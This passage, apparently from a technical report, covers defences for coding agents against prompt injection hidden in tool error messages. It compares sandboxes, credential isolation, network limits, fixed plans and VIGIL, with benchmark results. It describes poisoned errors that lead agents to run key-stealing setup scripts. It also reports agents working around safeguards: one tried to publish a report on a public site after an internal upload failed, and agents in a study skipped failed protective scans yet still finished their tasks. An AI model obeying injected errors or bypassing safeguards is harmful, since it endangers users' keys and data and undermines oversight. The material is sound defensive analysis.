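A short list of allowed commands would stop an agent from running an unfamiliar program named in a hostile error message. It would also block many legitimate repairs, because they often need a command that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that staff at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had to maintain lists by hand and that the harness rejected commands that chained several programs together.

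Users tend to make their lists of allowed commands too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. Claude Code ignores rules this broad while auto mode is on.

Even a careful list of approved commands restricts the agent only by command name. If the list includes a project's setup command, the agent can run it no matter what the script behind it contains.

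### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs, so it works regardless of why the agent chose the command. Anthropic distinguishes file limits, which keep a hijacked agent from changing sensitive system files, from network limits, which keep it from sending data to unapproved servers.

The two coding products have quite different defaults, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's documentation:

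| | Codex on a developer's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until someone turns it on |
| What it covers | Commands the model generates | Shell commands, but not file tools or MCP servers |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder |
| Network access | Off | With the sandbox on, each new address needs approval |

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials, so the user has to list the ones to protect. Anthropic says this sandbox isn't sufficient by itself for unattended work. A container or virtual machine can put the whole agent behind one boundary.

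Removing credentials before an agent starts work prevents a hostile error message from tricking the agent into revealing them. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. If the agent needs another package to make a repair, though, someone has to allow internet access or change the setup.

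When an agent needs to log in, the developer can give it an account with only the rights the task requires. Claude Code can also give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key only into requests to approved addresses, so a command that printed or leaked the placeholder would not reveal the key.

This protection covers only shell commands. In Kosman's attacks, the agent read the key with a separate file tool, so the developer would have to block that tool from reading the key too. Narrow credentials also cause more permission errors, which agents in Xu and Wu's experiment rarely fixed unless the message included the fix.

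OpenAI's own network policy for Codex allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This can interrupt legitimate repairs that need to download something. Claude Code reduces these interruptions when auto mode and the sandbox are both on. The agent names the addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the approval lasts only while that command runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users whose data must not mix, which limits how far one successful attack can spread.

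### When a safeguard causes an error

When a safeguard blocks a command, the agent has another error to fix, and one possible fix is to bypass the safeguard. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Claude Code also has a built-in fallback that lets the agent ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Depending on the settings, the user or the classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without another check. A strict setting turns this fallback off, and a second setting stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a firm limit should use both, although tools that can't work inside it will then fail until someone makes an exception.

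Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested what agents do when a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, fails. The errors contained no malicious instructions. In 41 of 249 runs with failures aimed at these steps, the agent continued without the protection. A second group of runs, with random failures, brought the total to 50. The agent still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so the user might not have noticed the missing protection.

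Ma and colleagues then had the harness enforce the protections. They observed no unprotected actions in 576 planned runs, but GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the harness just refused unsafe actions. When the harness also offered guidance on safe alternatives, the model finished 21 of 33. Most of the models in the study are old, and the benefit varied between them, but a refusal that points to a permitted repair can reduce the number of tasks that blocking leaves unfinished.

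The checks can also fail. Both coding products refuse an action when their reviewing model doesn't return a usable decision.

### Plans fixed before any tool output

In some designs, a planning model writes the agent's steps using only the user's request, so tool output can't change the plan. Tool output can still supply values, such as the amount on an invoice. CaMeL is a prominent example. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes how CaMeL uses a restricted interpreter to track where each value came from.

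A fixed plan would stop an agent from running a command that first appears in an error message, even if that command were the correct repair. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a network failure or an unexpected result can make the rest of a plan useless, so a practical agent needs a way to replan. If the planning model reads the error message when it replans, the attacker can influence the plan again.

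In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) explain why the obvious compromises fail. A plan that allows for every possible failure has to permit so many actions that it protects very little. Writing a new plan from the latest tool output makes the system as vulnerable to injection as an ordinary agent.

The Kaer system has a central planner that assigns work to other agents. When an agent fails, it must report a condition from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input artifact absent", and can't send the planner an explanation. The planner can then change the plan in only seven ways, such as repeating a step or giving it to another agent. The system checks the new plan against rules about which tools and agents the task may use. This approach is similar to Mehan's proposal for error codes, but Kaer's planner can still work out a new repair.

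Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require replanning. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve and 35.0% for a system with no defense. ControlValve is an earlier defense that fixes the permitted sequence of agents in advance. With no attacker present, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks and ControlValve 54.3%.

Kaer protects the planner from error-message injection, but not the agent that called the tool. That agent still reads the original error and could misuse the tools it already has. Mallick and colleagues exclude such misuse from the attacks Kaer defends against, so an agent with a command line would still need a sandbox.

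### Checking a repair before carrying it out

VIGIL, the defense that Lin and colleagues published in January 2026, lets the agent look for a new repair but checks it before anything happens:

1. **Set limits from the user's request.** Before reading any tool text, a model writes an outline of the task and a list of limits. For a travel booking, it might allow payments to businesses but not to private individuals.
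2. **Rewrite the tool text.** Another model removes commands and urgency from tool descriptions and results, leaving neutral statements.
3. **Explore possible repairs.** The agent proposes several sequences of actions and records what each would do, without executing them.
4. **Check before acting.** A model rejects any sequence that breaks the limits, then judges whether the rest are necessary for the user's request. The agent carries out a sequence that passes, or goes back and tries another.

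Lin and colleagues compared VIGIL with six other defenses on their own benchmark, SIREN. Among these, Spotlighting marks untrusted text, DeBERTa is a classifier that detects injections, and Tool-Filter chooses the permitted tools in advance. MELON detects suspicious calls by repeating steps with part of the prompt hidden, and DRIFT updates its rules as the agent works.

Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-max first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the task and avoided the attack.

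| Defense | Attack success, false errors | Safe completion, false errors | Attack success, all tool attacks | Safe completion, all tool attacks | Completion, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 49% | 13% / 9% | 74% / 59% | 16% / 13% | 80% / 65% |
| Spotlighting | 60% / 52% | 8% / 9% | 64% / 51% | 20% / 12% | 78% / 73% |
| DeBERTa | 33% / 29% | 4% / 5% | 47% / 33% | 11% / 10% | 44% / 35% |
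| Tool-Filter | 43% / 19% | 5% / 7% | 20% / 19% | 5% / 7% | 46% / 49% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 2% / 1% | 25% / 28% | 12% / 11% | 47% / 31% |
| MELON | 12% / 6% | 3% / 9% | 37% / 33% | 20% / 14% | 71% / 44% |
| DRIFT | 13% / 4% | 10% / 14% | 33% / 33% | 15% / 16% | 77% / 55% |
| VIGIL | 3% / 3% | 15% / 13% | 8% / 12% | 28% / 18% | 74% / 41% |

The error cases show the weakness of fixed plans. CaMeL stopped all 150 attacks with each model but safely completed only three tasks with Qwen3-max and two with Gemini. VIGIL let through five attacks with Qwen3-max and four with Gemini, but safely completed 22 and 19 tasks, respectively. With Gemini, DRIFT's results were within two cases of VIGIL's on both measures.

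VIGIL's safe completion rate in the error cases was only slightly higher than with no defense. In more than 80% of these cases, it avoided the attack but left the task unfinished, though some tasks may have had no available repair. With Gemini, it also reduced completion from 65% to 41% when there was no attack.

Across all tool attacks on Qwen3-max, removing VIGIL's final check raised the attack success rate from 8% to 45%. Removing its search for alternative repairs reduced safe completion from 28% to 9%.

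Lin and colleagues report no tests against attackers who adapted to VIGIL. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks broke eight injection defenses, succeeding more than half the time. VIGIL's 3% rate therefore applies only to fixed attacks. VIGIL also relies on a model's judgment for its final check, so it doesn't give the firm guarantee that blocking a network connection does.

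### One poisoned error, followed through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project, and the installation fails with an error that suggests a command. In one version, the command openly downloads and runs a program from an unfamiliar address. In the other, the command is the project's own setup command, as in the 0DIN demonstration, and it runs a script that downloads hostile code that tries to steal the developer's keys.

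The table shows what each safeguard would probably do by itself:

| Safeguard | Openly risky command | Harmless-looking setup command |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the user | Stops it if the user reads the prompt carefully | Probably passes |
| Approval by a classifier | Probably stops it | May pass, because the classifier might not know what the script does |
| List of allowed commands | Stops it | Passes if the list includes setup commands |
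| File sandbox | Runs it, but protects files outside the project from changes | The same |
| Separate credentials | Runs it, but there are no valuable keys to steal | The same |
| Network limits | Stop the download | Stop the download |
| Fixed plan | Stops it | Stops it, unless the plan already includes project setup |
| VIGIL's check | Probably stops it | May pass as a necessary step |

The network limit works in both cases because the attack needs one connection to fetch the hostile code and another to send the keys away. A legitimate setup command may also need to download something, so the user may have to decide whether to allow an address. This is often easier than deciding whether a script is safe, because a developer can ask why the project's setup needs to contact that server.

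None of these limits protects the project's own files from a command that has permission to change them. The developer should therefore review the changes before running the project outside the sandbox.

### Estimating the combined effect

The expected number of harmful actions is the product of four factors. The figures here are invented:

10,000 repairs a month × 0.1% poisoned errors × 20% compliance × 10% getting past the limits = 0.2 harmful actions a month.

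Ten of the errors are poisoned, the agent tries to obey two of them, and one harmful action gets through about every five months. Different safeguards change different factors:

| Factor | Illustrative value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per month | 10,000 | How much work the agent does, and how often its tools fail |
| Share of errors that are poisoned | 0.1% | Keeping strangers' text away from the agent |
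| Compliance | 20% | Model training, rewriting errors, and fixed plans |
| Share of actions that get past the limits | 10% | Approval, allowed-command lists, sandboxes, network limits and VIGIL's final check |

Separate credentials can prevent some harmful actions, but often they just limit the damage from those that succeed. A stolen key that can only read test data is much less serious than one that controls a company's servers.

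Anthropic's study with paid testers shows how much the last factor can vary. If a person's approval were the only limit and caught 13.6% of harmful actions, about 1.7 a month would get through. With a classifier that caught 89%, about 0.22 a month would get through.

Adding human review to the classifier would barely help, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. A designer therefore shouldn't multiply the failure rates of several safeguards without checking whether they miss the same commands. A network limit is a better second layer because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing that a command is dangerous.

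The 10% is also an average over many kinds of action. An attacker who used only commands that the limits allow would cause two harmful actions a month, or ten if the agent always obeyed.

Limits also block some legitimate repairs. If each repair involved one reviewed action and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, it would interrupt 40 legitimate repairs a month, far more than the two hostile actions it would review. Most of the 40 would need only a retry.

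In return, the agent can reasonably follow more of the advice in error messages. If limits stop 90% of the harmful actions, and a stopped action causes no loss, the break-even share of hostile next steps in the earlier calculation rises from about 1% to about 9%.
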